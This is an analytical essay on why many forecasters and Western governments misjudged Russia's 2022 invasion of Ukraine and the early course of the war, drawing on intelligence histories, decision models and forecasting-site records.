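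The claim that Putin knew the costs runs together two things: having information and believing it. The Russian government had plenty of information. The sanctions imposed after 2014 had already cost it an estimated 2.5–3% of annual GDP. But Driedger and Polianskii find signs of misplaced certainty, which is a decision-maker's false confidence that an outcome is predictable and favourable. Officials who defected described colleagues who told the leadership what it wanted to hear. Russia also left large reserves in Western institutions, where Western governments promptly froze them, and its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that nobody could have predicted such sanctions. The reserves are better evidence than Lavrov's remark, because a government that expected to lose the money had a strong reason to move it. (Moving it would also have tipped off the West, so even this is not conclusive.)

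Burns, the CIA director, gave Congress a similar account in March 2022. According to KEYT, he thought Putin had acted on the assumptions that Ukraine was weak, that France and Germany were averse to risk, that he had protected his economy against sanctions, and that his army could win quickly at minimal cost.

Some of the consequences of an invasion were hard to predict because Western governments had not yet decided on them. Hanania points out that these governments had not announced beforehand that they would cut Russian banks off from SWIFT, the messaging system banks use for international payments, although a threat has to be known to deter anyone. The sanctions after 2014 had largely spared oil and gas. A month into the war, Luttwak (2022) suggested that Russia might not have attacked if it had foreseen that Germany would cancel a new gas pipeline, arm Ukraine and rebuild its own forces.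 Analysts who predicted severe sanctions were right, but Putin's lower estimate of the sanctions fit how Western governments had behaved before.

In explaining how Putin weighed the costs, Driedger and Polianskii stress his growing acceptance of risk. A risk-acceptant leader prefers a gamble to a certain outcome with the same average value. Driedger found in a separate study that the Russian regime accepted greater risks in its offensive operations from the mid-2000s onwards, with a peak in 2022. Forecasters could not have used that finding, since nobody had measured the trend before the invasion. The explanation is also partly circular, because the invasion it is meant to explain is the most extreme point on the trend. In December 2021, however, Aslund (2021) made a related argument, that a strongman with few good options for keeping power calculates risk differently.

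Commentators in Russia also made the error of mirror-imaging, which the superforecaster Robert de Neufville had admitted to. Victor Mironenko, who headed a centre for Ukrainian research at the Russian Academy of Sciences, warned that Ukraine would become "another Afghanistan". He and the analyst in *The Moscow Times* lived in Russia and spoke the language, but they saw the costs much as outsiders did, rather than as the people making the decision did.

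Keir Giles of Chatham House, a British think tank, thought that Russia was using its troops to frighten Western governments into concessions, and that it could hurt Ukraine in ways that would do Russia less harm than sending in tanks. Russia Matters' *Parsing the Evidence*, a digest of expert views from late January 2022, summarises the opposite case by Rob Lee, a former Marine officer then working on a doctorate in war studies. Lee also weighed what Russia stood to gain and lose, but he concluded that a ground invasion was likely. He argued that smaller operations would probably not solve Russia's main problem, which was a hostile Ukraine growing stronger with Western help. The Kremlin might therefore see a major escalation as less harmful to Russia now than later.

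Simon Saradzhyan, whose work appears in the same digest, had studied seven occasions on which Putin probably had to decide whether to send in troops. Putin sent them on three, and only when he saw an acute threat, had a reasonable hope of success and had run out of non-military options. In November Saradzhyan thought the threat was present and the hope of success was growing, but that Putin still had other options. Kagan later came to think Putin had already given up on those options. *Weakness is Lethal* (Bugayova, Stepanenko and Kagan, 2023) argues that Putin invaded because he believed his other efforts to control Ukraine had failed and that installing a friendly government in Kyiv would be "safe and easy".

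Driedger and Polianskii, who had themselves thought an invasion unlikely, argue that so many capable people trusted the argument because the evidence was uneven. Researchers had documented thoroughly that Russia's elite lived off corruption, that its leaders put the regime's survival first, and that its military operations had usually tried to limit risks. All three suggested that Russia would be cautious. The evidence of recklessness was thinner and more ambiguous. Russian agents had killed people abroad and hacked the German parliament, but a calculating leader who expected to get away with it might have ordered the same things. Analysts therefore relied on what they had studied most and could easily recall. This explanation is plausible, but the survey cannot test it, because it compares what forecasters wrote, not how they reached their views.

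### How one belief reverses the decision

A small calculation shows how much depended on Putin's expectation of a quick victory. The figures are invented. Suppose a leader thinks an invasion can end either in a quick victory, which he values at +100, or in a long war, which he values at −150. Not invading is worth 0. If he puts the chance of a quick victory at p, the expected value of invading is

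100p − 150(1 − p) = 250p − 150

This is positive when p is above 60%.

| Whose estimate | Chance of quick victory | Expected value of invading | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst's | 30% | −75 | Hold back |
| Leader's | 80% | +50 | Invade |

The leader and the analyst agree about every cost, and both choose the option with the higher expected value. They differ only in how likely they think a quick victory is. An analyst who assumes a 30% chance of a quick victory when calculating the leader's best option will confidently predict peace, and studying sanctions and casualties further will only make the analyst more confident.

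The other errors change how sure of victory the leader needs to be. If he believes he is losing Ukraine, so that not invading is worth −50, he will invade if he puts his chance of winning above 40%. If he thinks threats alone would win him concessions worth 25, the threshold is 70%. If he is so secure at home that a long war would be no worse than −60 for him, it is 37.5%. If he both feels secure at home and thinks he is losing Ukraine, the threshold falls to about 6%, so he would attack even if he accepted the analyst's figure of 30%.

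### Whether Putin was irrational

After the invasion, many people concluded that Putin had not been thinking rationally, including, according to Lawfare, the former British prime minister Boris Johnson and the American senator Mitt Romney. Biden called Putin's ambition to unite Russian speakers "irrational", and H. R. McMaster, a former US national security adviser, said he did not think Putin was a rational actor. The political scientists John Mearsheimer and Sebastian Rosato quote and dispute both statements in *The Russian invasion was a rational act* (UnHerd, 2023). They consider a state's decision rational if its leaders rely on a credible theory of how the world works and choose a policy through open, vigorous debate, and they think the decision to invade met both conditions.

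There is little evidence of open debate among Putin's officials. Three days before the invasion, he had them endorse his policy on television one after another. When Sergei Naryshkin, the head of foreign intelligence, suggested giving the West a chance to talk, Putin, visibly angry, demanded a yes or no on the separatist territories. The event was staged, and real deliberation might have taken place earlier in private. But according to Driedger and Polianskii, Western officials have reported that even supposedly prominent Russian security advisers were startled to learn of views Putin had expressed to foreign counterparts.

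Mark Cancian, a defence analyst, reached a similar conclusion without relying on deliberation. In CSIS's *Putin’s Invasion Was Immoral but Not Irrational* he argues that the plan rested on five assumptions that had good evidence behind them and proved wrong:

- Ukrainians were divided, and 40% had told pollsters that they would not defend the country.
- Zelensky was a weak leader, with an approval rating of about 31%.
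- The Russian army was effective, as it had appeared to be in Crimea and Syria.
- The Ukrainian army was weak and poorly equipped.
- Western countries would be slow to send arms.

Cancian adds that the war was still close, and that Russia might have won if Zelensky had fled or Russian troops had held the airport at Hostomel. Luttwak's implied reply is that a prudent planner does not count on several best-case scenarios at once. If each of the five assumptions had an 80% chance of being true, and they were independent, all five would hold only 33% of the time (0.8⁵). They were not independent, since a divided country is also more likely to have a weak leader and a weak army, and the plan might have survived one failure. Its chance of success would therefore have been higher than 33%, but still well below the 80% chance of each assumption.

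A 1995 paper by the political scientist James Fearon, which Driedger and Polianskii draw on, gives the standard account of how rational leaders can end up in a costly war. Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1. The first would win a war with probability p, and fighting would cost the first state a and the second state b. The first prefers any share above p − a to war, and the second prefers conceding any share below p + b to war. Because both costs are positive, some division always exists that both prefer to war. High costs therefore make war puzzling but do not rule it out.

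One of Fearon's solutions is private information. Each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and each has reasons to bluff. Suppose Russia puts its chance of winning at 0.9 and Ukraine puts Russia's chance at 0.4. Russia will demand at least 0.9 − a and Ukraine will concede at most 0.4 + b, so a deal is possible only if the costs a and b add up to at least 0.5.

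A deal that suits both sides today may also fail if one of them expects the other to break it later, which is known as the commitment problem. Lee thought Moscow saw Ukraine's growing strength as a long-term threat, and a stronger Ukraine could not easily promise never to join NATO. Hanania notes that a Russian promise not to invade again would be equally hard to enforce.

When a congressman asked Burns whether Putin was crazy, Burns said he was not, but had become more insulated and more fixed in his views, according to PBS's *CIA, NSA directors testify in House Intelligence hearing*. Burns's view seems to fit the evidence best. Putin appears to have pursued a consistent goal while acting on beliefs that better-informed advisers might have corrected. Some of those beliefs were common elsewhere, since American officials also greatly overestimated the Russian army. Forecasters needed to estimate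 what Putin believed, which they could do without deciding whether to call him rational. Cancian suspects that analysts call Putin deluded partly because it excuses them for being surprised.

### How much confidence the argument deserved

Arguments that a war would be too costly to happen are usually right, because most crises do not end in major war. *Revenge of the Experts* (Rao 2026) reports that, in a database of international crises since 1945, those that began with a nonviolent military move, such as a mobilisation, escalated to serious clashes or full-scale war about 19% of the time. But the figure was about 69% where leaders saw the threat as existential, and analysts disagreed about whether Putin saw Ukraine that way.

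The same argument can support a low starting estimate without supporting a flat "No", because all four of its premises must hold. Suppose that in December 2021 a commentator was 95% sure that the costs would be heavy and, assuming each earlier premise was true, 70% sure that Putin expected those costs, 70% sure that he weighed them as outsiders did, and 70% sure that he thought less costly options would work. The probability that all four premises hold is then 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 33%. If any of them fails, suppose there is still a 50% chance that Putin holds back for some other reason. The chance of an invasion is then half of 67%, or about 34%, almost the same as the Metaculus community's 35% in mid-December.

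Several forecasters left room for doubt. Henry Hale, a specialist on Russian public opinion, thought an invasion might not happen if "Putin understands all this, as one hopes he does". The economist Sergei Guriev noted that Putin might see benefits that outsiders did not. Driedger and Polianskii report that the more guarded forecasts fared better, but this comparison rests on one invasion, which was almost certain to favor them. Rao's 19% escalation rate gives a better reason for caution. Over many crises that escalate at that rate, a forecaster who always says 30% gets an average Brier score of 0.166, which is better than the 0.183 of one who always says 2%, even though 30% is too high.

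Cautious forecasters also need to know what evidence would change their minds. Kagan and his co-authors had advised readers to look for solid evidence that Putin's calculations had fundamentally changed before taking the reported invasion plan at face value. Luttwak's troop count was not such evidence, because a force of 150,000 looked like a bluff if Putin expected Ukrainians to fight but might have looked adequate to him if he expected their government to collapse. Evidence of his expectations had to come from people who could see Russian plans. Britain's unproven claim on 22 January that Russia was looking to install a pro-Russian leader in Kyiv was evidence of this kind, because such a plan would make most sense if the Kremlin thought the city would fall easily. The claim gave sceptics reason to think an invasion at least somewhat more likely, but five days later Kagan and his co-authors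 repeated their forecast of no full invasion.

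## How governments judged the same warnings

Commentators who doubted the invasion could not see Russia's plans. Governments allied with the United States learned a good deal about those plans, but several still did not expect an invasion.

Biden gave the British, French, German and Italian leaders some of the intelligence at the G20 summit in Rome on 30–31 October 2021. Jones reports that all of them except the British prime minister found an invasion implausible. By early November about 90,000 Russian troops were near the border, and American officials had begun sharing specifics with Zelensky and European officials, according to OPB's *Path to war in Ukraine was laid in months of plans, warnings* (2022).

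In mid-November Avril Haines, the US director of national intelligence, briefed the ambassadors of all 30 NATO members in Brussels. French and German officials questioned why Putin would attack and said he would struggle to occupy Ukraine with the troops he had assembled. Others thought the build-up was an exercise, a bluff or the prelude to a limited attack. The British, Canadian, Estonian, Latvian and Lithuanian ambassadors agreed with Haines. When Haines met NATO's intelligence chiefs, some flatly rejected the idea of an invasion, and others feared that a strong NATO response would provoke one.

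### The United States and Britain

Some of Biden's own officials also thought Russia was trying to intimidate Ukraine, but the intelligence persuaded the majority. In *La guerre d'Ukraine et le renseignement*, the historian Ramos (2022) attributes the American success to years of recruiting that gave Washington sources high in the Kremlin, the agencies' return to Russia and China after a long preoccupation with terrorism, and Burns's experience as ambassador in Moscow. Analysts can always find such reasons after a success, and the same agencies with the same strengths misjudged how the war would go. Britain's signals intelligence agency and its foreign intelligence service, MI6, also supplied evidence of Russian intentions, so British ministers did not have to rely entirely on the Americans.

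The American and British governments both acted before they were sure Russia would invade. Officials from several American agencies planned for the first two weeks after a Russian move, with scenarios ranging from a show of force to the occupation of most of Ukraine. They considered refugees, cyberattacks and cuts in gas supplies to Europe. In December the US military sent specialists to Kyiv to look for Russian malware in transport and military networks. The intelligence also strengthened the case in London for sending Ukraine anti-tank missiles.

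### France

France's military intelligence service, the DRM, knew about the build-up. General Jacques Langlade de Montgros, who later ran the service, said its understanding had been "clear and comprehensive" since Russia's exercises in September 2021, but that it had been unsure when and how an attack would come. Its analysts thought that Russia would wait for better weather if it attacked at all.

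General Thierry Burkhard, chief of the French defence staff, told *Le Monde* in March 2022 that the Americans had said Russia would attack, while the French services had thought that conquering Ukraine would have "a monstrous cost" and that Russia had other options. The French services, like many commentators, were right on the first point. By August 2023 American officials put Russian casualties at about 300,000, including 120,000 dead. Burkhard also said that France had considered an invasion possible. The DRM changed its view on the evening before the attack, after receiving intelligence from NATO allies.

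General Eric Vidaud, the head of the DRM, left his post at the end of March, seven months after his appointment. Unnamed sources told the press that his briefings on the Russian threat had been insufficient. Burkhard had attributed the judgement to "our services" in general, so the mistake probably went beyond Vidaud's briefings, even if they were insufficient. Ifri, a French foreign policy institute, blamed a wider European habit of thought and argued that Europeans should reflect on their disbelief and relearn the role of military force in a state's power.

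### Germany

A new German government took office on 8 December 2021, five days after the White House published its estimate of 175,000 troops. In late January Bruno Kahl, head of the foreign intelligence service (BND), said Russia was prepared to attack but had not yet decided to. On 16 February the BND told a parliamentary committee that Russia could attack at any time but had not given the order.

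Those statements were close to what American officials were saying in public until 18 February. But according to *Caught off guard?* (Michaels 2024), a study of German warnings before the war, the BND warned later than other Western services and seemed less confident about Putin's intentions. The German government also did less, sending Ukraine helmets instead of weapons and moving slowly to halt Nord Stream 2, a new pipeline for Russian gas. On 18 February journalists at *Der Spiegel* described a mood in which Americans and Britons were seen as scaremongering while Germans and French looked for solutions.

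Kahl arrived in Kyiv for talks on the evening of 23 February. The invasion began a few hours later, and he reportedly escaped in a 40-hour drive. He has since said that his service was confident of a large-scale invasion two weeks before it began, and that he knew the dangers when he made the trip at the Ukrainian government's request. According to press reports, however, he told Burns shortly before the attack that it would not happen. The trip fits the press reports better, because a spy chief who expected an attack that night would probably have stayed away, although he might have expected war later.

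In October 2022 Kahl told a parliamentary hearing that the BND had warned for years that Putin would use force, and that people had dismissed the warnings as fearmongering. Months later the vice-chancellor, Robert Habeck, accused the service of warning late and making mistaken early estimates. Both men had reasons to blame somebody else. Michaels leaves open whether the BND failed to collect the evidence, misjudged it, or gave good warnings that ministers ignored.

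### Ukraine

Ukraine's military intelligence service had worked closely with the CIA since about 2016. The CIA had trained its officers and built 12 secret bases near the Russian border, and the two services had moved from sharing analysis to sharing raw information. Budanov, the Ukrainian service's chief, said in November that his estimate of when Russia would attack was almost the same as the Americans'.

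Ukraine's political leaders were harder to persuade. On 2 November, during the climate summit in Glasgow, Blinken told Zelensky there were strong signs that Russia planned a large-scale invasion. Zelensky thought the information was too vague and that, if the danger was urgent, the Americans should have sent advanced weapons much earlier. When his foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, pressed American officials for details later that month, they gave him none. In late January Zelensky still described the build-up as psychological pressure.

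Many Ukrainian commanders wrongly expected the main attack to come in the Donbas, where the war had continued since 2014. They regarded the Russian troops north of Kyiv as a diversion, too few to capture the city and badly placed to cross difficult ground. When Russia attacked, its forces in the north outnumbered the defenders by 12 to 1. They also surprised the defenders at Hostomel airport, although Burns had told Zelensky in January that Russia planned to seize it.

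On the evening of 22 February, while Kuleba was in Washington, American officials decided to give him an urgent warning and cleared the text for release in 15 minutes. He learned which Russian units would attack, what their targets were and in what order they would act, and he told Zelensky to prepare the country for war. The invasion began about a day later.

### Capability was clear and intention was not

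An adversary's capability is what its forces could do, and its intention is what its leaders mean to do with them. Ramos cites Korea in 1950, Afghanistan in 1979 and Iraq in 1990 as earlier cases in which spotting troops near a border was not enough to conclude that an invasion was imminent.

Putin's secrecy made his intentions even harder to judge. In February, American analysts were puzzled that Russian field commanders had not received the war plans and that troops arriving near the border did not know they were likely to fight. Those officers' intercepted conversations could have sounded much the same whether Putin was preparing an invasion or a bluff. Douglas Nicoll, a British official who studied strategic warning in the 1980s, had concluded that a state may prepare for up to a year but then mobilise and deploy its forces quickly. An ally that insisted on proof of the final order would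 therefore have had almost no time to act.

But uncertainty about Putin's intentions was a reason to say "we don't know", not to conclude that he would hold back. Estonia's foreign intelligence service reported that Russian forces would be ready for a full-scale attack from the second half of February, after which "only a political decision is required". The BND's message of 16 February was almost the same, and American officials had long said that they knew of no decision. French analysts and German officials reasoned that an invasion would do Russia too much harm for Putin to order it. The Americans had a detailed Russian invasion plan and prepared for the worst case.

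### Iraq and the evidence that allies could not check

American claims about Iraqi weapons, which proved false, had damaged the credibility of US intelligence. Ramos thinks the damage lasted, even among allied services. Biden's advisers worried about it in October 2021, and Blinken told the UN on 17 February 2022 that he knew some people were recalling earlier intelligence that had turned out to be wrong.

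The memory of Iraq helps explain why allies demanded proof, but not why some of them forecast peace. British intelligence had been wrong about Iraq too, yet British ministers believed the new warnings. Burkhard attributed the French error to the expected cost of a war and did not mention American dishonesty. The DRM's late change of mind also suggests it was willing to trust allied intelligence once it found the evidence strong enough. An official who already thinks an invasion absurd can easily cite Iraq as a further reason for doubt, so mentions of Iraq are weak evidence that it caused the disbelief.

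There is better evidence that partial sharing mattered. After the Brussels briefing, the allies asked for more proof, and the Americans and British supplied some. The Americans withheld most of the raw material in case a leak exposed their sources, and the French and German governments remained unconvinced. One of the four German policymakers Michaels interviewed had been skeptical of the published American and British assessments because their sources were unknown. Zelensky and his advisers had a similar complaint.

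But the Estonian, Latvian and Lithuanian ambassadors heard the same edited briefing in Brussels as their French and German colleagues, and they believed it. They probably already had a darker view of Russia. More detail did not always help. Zelensky remained doubtful after Burns told him about Hostomel, though the very specific warnings of the last two days before the invasion did have an effect. They were more persuasive partly because Putin had by then given the order to invade, so the Americans could not have shared the same evidence in November.

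### The warnings of German experts

If distrust of secret sources had been the main obstacle, we would expect German officials to have listened to warnings from analysts who worked from public evidence. Michaels looked for such warnings dating from 1 November 2021 to 23 February 2022. She collected 325 items by researchers at four think tanks and by four academics, then removed those that were irrelevant, behind a paywall, or in audio or video. She judged the great majority of the rest to be timely, accurate and convincing.

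Some forecasts were impressive. In mid-December Mykhailo Samus wrote that Russia was ready to attack and might do so from Belarus, Crimea, the Donbas and Transnistria, a breakaway region of Moldova. On 21 December Gustav Gressel used open-source reports of troop movements to argue that Russia could launch a large-scale invasion in January or February. He added that Putin would expect little resistance and that Moscow was underestimating Ukraine's will to fight. Gressel came close to predicting both the invasion and strong resistance, and Scott Alexander's quick search found no pundit who had predicted both.

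Michaels's high overall mark seems generous, though. Her definition of a warning covers any claim about future harm, so her survey includes warnings about cyberattacks and Russian attempts to divide Europe. On 16 December one of her experts, Dumitru Minzarari, expected Russia to attack if its demands went unmet but called the risk of a large-scale conventional invasion "very small". On 25 January Margarete Klein thought an open invasion of the Donbas was the most likely outcome, but by 16 February she expected an attack that went further. Another expert, Gwendolyn Sasse, said on 21 February that a large-scale attack was increasingly likely but did not expect it before 25 February.

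Michaels lists the warnings but does not report how many items were reassuring, so her study cannot show what an official who read all the German commentary would have concluded. She also left out some well-known academics because they had written little or did not meet her other criteria. One of them, Johannes Varwick, was more conciliatory towards Russia and well connected among policymakers. He may have had more influence on the government than some of the people she studied.

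Many of the six experts Michaels interviewed had warned in public that an invasion was possible, but most had thought, or hoped, until the end that it would do Russia too much harm to be worthwhile. Hindsight may have changed their memories, but if the memories are accurate, these experts did not expect the invasion they were warning about. Few of the warnings Michaels quotes contain a number, so an official who read that the threat was "real" and should be taken "seriously" could not tell whether the writer meant a 10% or a 70% chance.

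German officials had other reasons for not listening. Experts told Michaels that the government had shown little interest in discussing a large-scale attack, and some officials admitted that they had not been receptive enough to warnings from eastern Europe. Michaels says that British and American academics advise policymakers more regularly, for example by giving evidence to parliament, and so know better what officials need to hear. Her interviewees also complained that German universities had too little money for research on eastern Europe. The study shows that Germany had specific, well-argued public warnings well before the invasion, but not that those warnings outweighed the reassurance.

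### What it would have cost to believe the warnings

Governments that believed the warnings would have had to make difficult decisions. A German minister who accepted them would have had to reconsider the gas pipeline, arms exports and years of policy towards Russia. Some NATO officials thought that preparing for war might bring it about. It is hard to show that these concerns affected anyone's judgement, because officials rarely record that they would prefer a warning to be false. The lack of interest that the German experts described is the closest thing to direct evidence.

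After about a month of briefings, Jones reports, the allies agreed to start planning in case the Americans were right, even though they still disagreed about the intelligence. This agreement allowed France and Germany to prepare for a war they did not expect.

Ukraine had the most to lose from public alarm about an invasion. Zelensky told Biden in January to "calm down the messaging", because the warnings were causing panic in the markets. One estimate put the economic damage above $15 billion, which Ukraine would have suffered even if Russia had never attacked. He also feared that full mobilisation would let Putin claim that Ukraine was provoking a war. Zelensky later defended his public calm by arguing that people flee during chaos. If the government sowed chaos before the invasion, he said, "the Russians will devour us".

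Zelensky had raised the danger of panic with Blinken in November and with Burns and Blinken in January, so his concern about it was more than an excuse invented after the war began. His intelligence services had made contingency plans and held an exercise while he was reassuring the public. The Ukrainian government could reasonably have thought an invasion quite likely and still judged that saying so would do more harm than good.

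But the defence does not explain everything. Zelensky also said of the Russian build-up, "At the time we thought these were threats," and an intelligence adviser close to him has admitted believing until the last moment that Putin was bluffing. General Valery Zaluzhny, the commander-in-chief, wanted to mobilise faster, but "political barriers" held him back. The president's policy of calm could explain that delay, since faster mobilisation would have been visible, but not the commanders' mistaken belief that the troops north of Kyiv were a diversion. Calm was probably a deliberate policy, but it also suited leaders who doubted that the invasion would come.

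It also hurt civilians, who had no clear warning from their own government when deciding whether to leave. The Metaculus user who left for Lviv had relied on the forecasting website instead.

The Ukrainian government's calm, which was partly meant to prevent panic, also misled its allies. At the Brussels briefing, sceptics argued that even Ukraine had doubts. Zelensky later recalled that his own intelligence agencies and those of his partners had all seen the risks differently. Each government could therefore cite the others' doubts to support its own.

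### Publishing intelligence as a tactic

Biden's officials published intelligence to reach people whom private briefings could not persuade, and to disrupt Russia's preparations. Staff from several agencies told the intelligence services which secrets they wanted to share with allies or the public, and intelligence experts decided what could be released without revealing sources or methods. Burns and Haines supported the policy, although earlier intelligence chiefs had usually been reluctant to publish.

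The American government had publicized intelligence before. Ramos cites the photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba that the Kennedy administration released in 1962, the claims about Iraq in 2002–03, and a statement on Russian election interference in October 2016. The volume and speed of the 2021–22 releases were new. Officials often released material shortly before meetings with their Russian counterparts to pressure them, and they described possible Russian pretexts in advance so that fewer people would believe them.

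Publishing the warnings did not prevent the invasion. Ramos thinks it probably disrupted and delayed the attack, giving Ukraine more time to prepare. That is possible, but confirming it would require knowing Putin's original timetable. Ramos also credits the releases with helping to unite NATO, but finds they had little effect outside the West. They did not persuade France or Germany before the invasion. When Biden telephoned several NATO leaders with the latest assessment on 18 February, some still had doubts.

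Naming dates made the warnings easier to dismiss, because sceptics could say that the Americans had been wrong again when a date passed without an attack. Officials had thought an attack likely on 20 January, and Biden told allies that it could come on 16 February, but none came on either day. A warning with a date a week too early was still useful to a government that needed months to prepare. Kahl said in 2023 that the British and Americans had been "a little more courageous" in their assessments and had got the timing right after getting it wrong before.

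Because each release also puts sources at risk, Jones does not expect publication on this scale to become normal practice.

The success of the February warnings made it tempting to publish weaker evidence. After the invasion, the White House tried to deter Russia from using chemical weapons by warning that it might do so, based on what Ramos calls approximate intelligence. One American official defended such releases by saying, "It doesn't have to be solid intelligence when we talk about it," and thought it more important to speak before Putin acted. Allies of a government that follows this principle have good reason to discount its next warning, because they cannot tell whether the evidence is as strong as it was in February 2022.

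## What the insiders got wrong in Ukraine and Iraq

The American officials who correctly predicted the invasion were wrong to expect that Russia would take Kyiv within days or weeks. Their agencies had also been wrong about Iraq's weapons twenty years earlier, for different reasons.

### Forecasts of Kyiv's fall

In closed briefings on 2 and 3 February 2022, General Milley told members of Congress that Russia could take Kyiv within 72 hours of a full-scale invasion. He said 15,000 Ukrainian and 4,000 Russian soldiers would probably die, according to congressional sources in Fox News' *Gen. Milley says Kyiv could fall within 72 hours*. Intelligence reports predicted that the city might fall within a week or two, according to The Intercept's *The CIA Thought Putin Would Quickly Conquer Ukraine*. According to *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021* (Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner,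 2024), Oleksiy Danilov, the secretary of Ukraine's National Security and Defence Council, recalls hearing that Russia would conquer the country in four to five days.

Officials evidently believed these forecasts, because they acted on them. The CIA planned covert support for a guerrilla war against Russian occupiers, and the administration secretly withdrew some of its covert personnel from Ukraine. It sent them back when Kyiv held.

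They later disagreed about why they had wrongly forecast a quick Ukrainian defeat. In March 2022 Avril Haines said that the agencies had correctly judged that Putin was underestimating Ukrainian resistance, but had done less well at predicting his army's problems, according to the Washington Examiner's *Botched assessment of Ukraine's will to fight mirrors Afghan intel failures*. Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, head of the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, admitted that he had questioned the Ukrainians' will to fight. In May he said that the agencies as a whole had never shared that view, according to *U.S. intelligence agencies review what they got wrong on Russia's invasion* (Merchant and Lee, 2022). Analysts had doubted that Ukraine had the forces to hold out.

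The State Department's small Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) was apparently the only agency to predict how effective Ukrainian resistance would be, according to a CNN report quoted in *State Department & Intelligence* (Twardy, 2022).

Forecasters outside government made the same mistake as most of the insiders. On the first day of the war, Metaculus users put the chance that Kyiv would fall by 1 April as high as 90%. Their estimate dropped from 78% to 72% on the first Saturday, after a defiant speech by Zelensky and a report that Ukrainians had repelled Russian paratroopers. The table shows four forecasts that Astral Codex Ten collected a few days into the war, with Brier scores based on the outcomes.

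| Question | Site | Forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will Kyiv fall by 1 April? | Metaculus | 69% | No | 0.48 |
| Will Russia control Kyiv on 2 April? | Manifold | 54% | No | 0.29 |
| Will three of six big cities fall by 1 June? | Metaculus | 71% | No | 0.50 |
| Will Zelensky be president on 22 April? | Polymarket | 42% | Yes | 0.34 |

All four forecasts did worse than a constant 50% forecast would have. They made largely the same error, since each depended on how strong the Russian army was. The crowd was not an independent check on the agencies either, because Milley's estimate that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours had been in the news for weeks.

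### Access to a plan and judgement about a war

Insiders had privileged access to the Russian plan, but only ordinary judgement about how the war would go. Putin decided to invade, and the preparations left evidence that intelligence agencies could collect, such as written plans, conversations and shipments of blood. The course of the war depended on how thousands of Ukrainian soldiers, Russian drivers and local officials would behave under fire, which nobody had decided in advance and no stolen document could reveal.

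Access to Russian plans may even have misled the insiders. In October 2021 American intelligence officials assessed that the Russians believed they could take Kyiv in 72 hours, and Milley later gave Congress the same figure. The match could be a coincidence, since three days is an obvious round number. But Putin's subordinates told him what he wanted to hear, and an American analyst who read their plans would have picked up some of their optimism.

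The agencies also had relevant evidence about Ukraine that they hardly used. American, British and Canadian officers had trained Ukrainian units for years. Hew Strachan, a military historian, writes that in Britain at least, officials filed the trainers' reports under "defense engagement" and did not pass them to the people assessing the balance of forces. American agencies had seen private polls suggesting strong support for resistance. The Cipher Brief's *What Analysts Missed Before Russia's Invasion* points out that US agencies do not generally have their analysts study friendly countries. They therefore knew much less about Ukraine, whose behaviour surprised them, than about Russia.

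The Intercept's sources blame the error about Russia on too much reliance on satellites and intercepts, which could count tanks but not reveal corruption, but this explains only part of it. Robert Ashley, a former head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, said that analysts had known about low morale, drug and alcohol abuse, and the lack of experienced sergeants, but had not foreseen how badly these weaknesses would compound one another. Scholars had also written openly about corruption in the Russian army. Neither the agencies nor anyone else had a reliable way to turn such facts into a forecast.

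Outsiders can therefore give an insider's claims extra weight only where the private evidence covers them. On Kyiv's fall, Milley was one well-informed observer among many. The public had difficulty seeing this because the same officials forecast both the invasion and Kyiv's fall with the same air of authority.

### The CSIS study and its critics

Cohen and O'Brien's *The Russia-Ukraine War* (2024), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, is the most detailed criticism of the expert forecasts. Cohen and O'Brien collected 181 think-tank reports, articles and other analyses, sorted them by what they said about each army and the likely war, and discussed the results in three workshops. They found that specialists on the Russian military were nearly unanimous. *The Economist*, for example, had written that Russia might reach Kyiv "perhaps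 as easily as American forces reached Baghdad". Much of the dissent came from outside the specialist group, including from retired officers who had helped train the Ukrainians.

In his foreword to the study, Strachan explains how counting troops misled analysts. Commentators compared Russia's 900,000 active troops with Ukraine's 209,000, a ratio of more than four to one. But the force Russia was expected to assemble at the border numbered about 175,000, fewer than Ukraine's whole active army. Strachan also thinks Americans imagined the Russian attack as a copy of their own invasion of Iraq, with an overwhelming air campaign followed by a fast drive to the capital.

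Cohen and O'Brien blame groupthink, which they attribute to the structure of the profession. The specialists were few, had mostly trained in political science, studied Russia rather than Ukraine, and cited one another approvingly. Much of their funding came from the US Defense Department, which had little interest in hearing that Russia was weak.

Cohen and O'Brien also reject several excuses for the analysts' mistakes, in passages that NIPP's *Documentation* (2024) reprints. One excuse, close to an argument by Mark Cancian, is that the analysts were nearly right because Russia almost held Hostomel airport. Cohen and O'Brien reply that a column driving from the airport into a hostile city full of armed civilians would probably have met the kind of resistance that Russia met in Mariupol. Another excuse is that Putin ruined a sound military plan. They answer that the army was responsible for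 its own poor logistics and for the tactics that exposed its armoured columns to ambush. A third is that war is unpredictable, and they respond that analysts who believed this should have sounded less certain.

Critics had begun answering Cohen and O'Brien two years earlier, when the two first made their argument in the press. In June 2022, Dougherty (2022), a former Pentagon adviser, argued in *Strange Debacle* that analysts had reasonably assumed Russia would follow its own doctrine. Instead, Russian commanders sent small units forward without the infantry and artillery support that the doctrine prescribes. Dougherty also defends the habit of assuming a competent enemy, arguing that overestimating an opponent wastes resources but underestimating one leads to catastrophe. Iraq is a strong counterexample, since an overestimate of its weapons helped start a war. Overestimating Russia may also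 have delayed arms deliveries to Ukraine, though nobody can prove by how much.

Renz (2023), in *Western Estimates of Russian Military Capabilities and the Invasion of Ukraine*, calls it a fallacy to blame the specialists. Many had warned after 2014 that the easy capture of Crimea proved little about Russia's ability to fight a capable enemy. In Renz's account, politicians and pundits built up the image of an invincible Russia and ignored the specialists' caveats. Renz also denies that specialists generally agreed that Russia would win quickly.

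The apparent conflict with the CSIS finding may arise because the two works draw on different writing. Cohen and O'Brien concentrated on prominent publications and commentary about the coming war, while Renz relied heavily on years of scholarly work on the Russian military. Specialists could have been careful in their journal articles while the best-known of them sounded certain in the newspapers. Renz argues persuasively that better analysis could not have reliably predicted the outcome. That strengthens the charge of overconfidence, because anyone who knew how hard the outcome was to predict had no grounds for a forecast of 90%.

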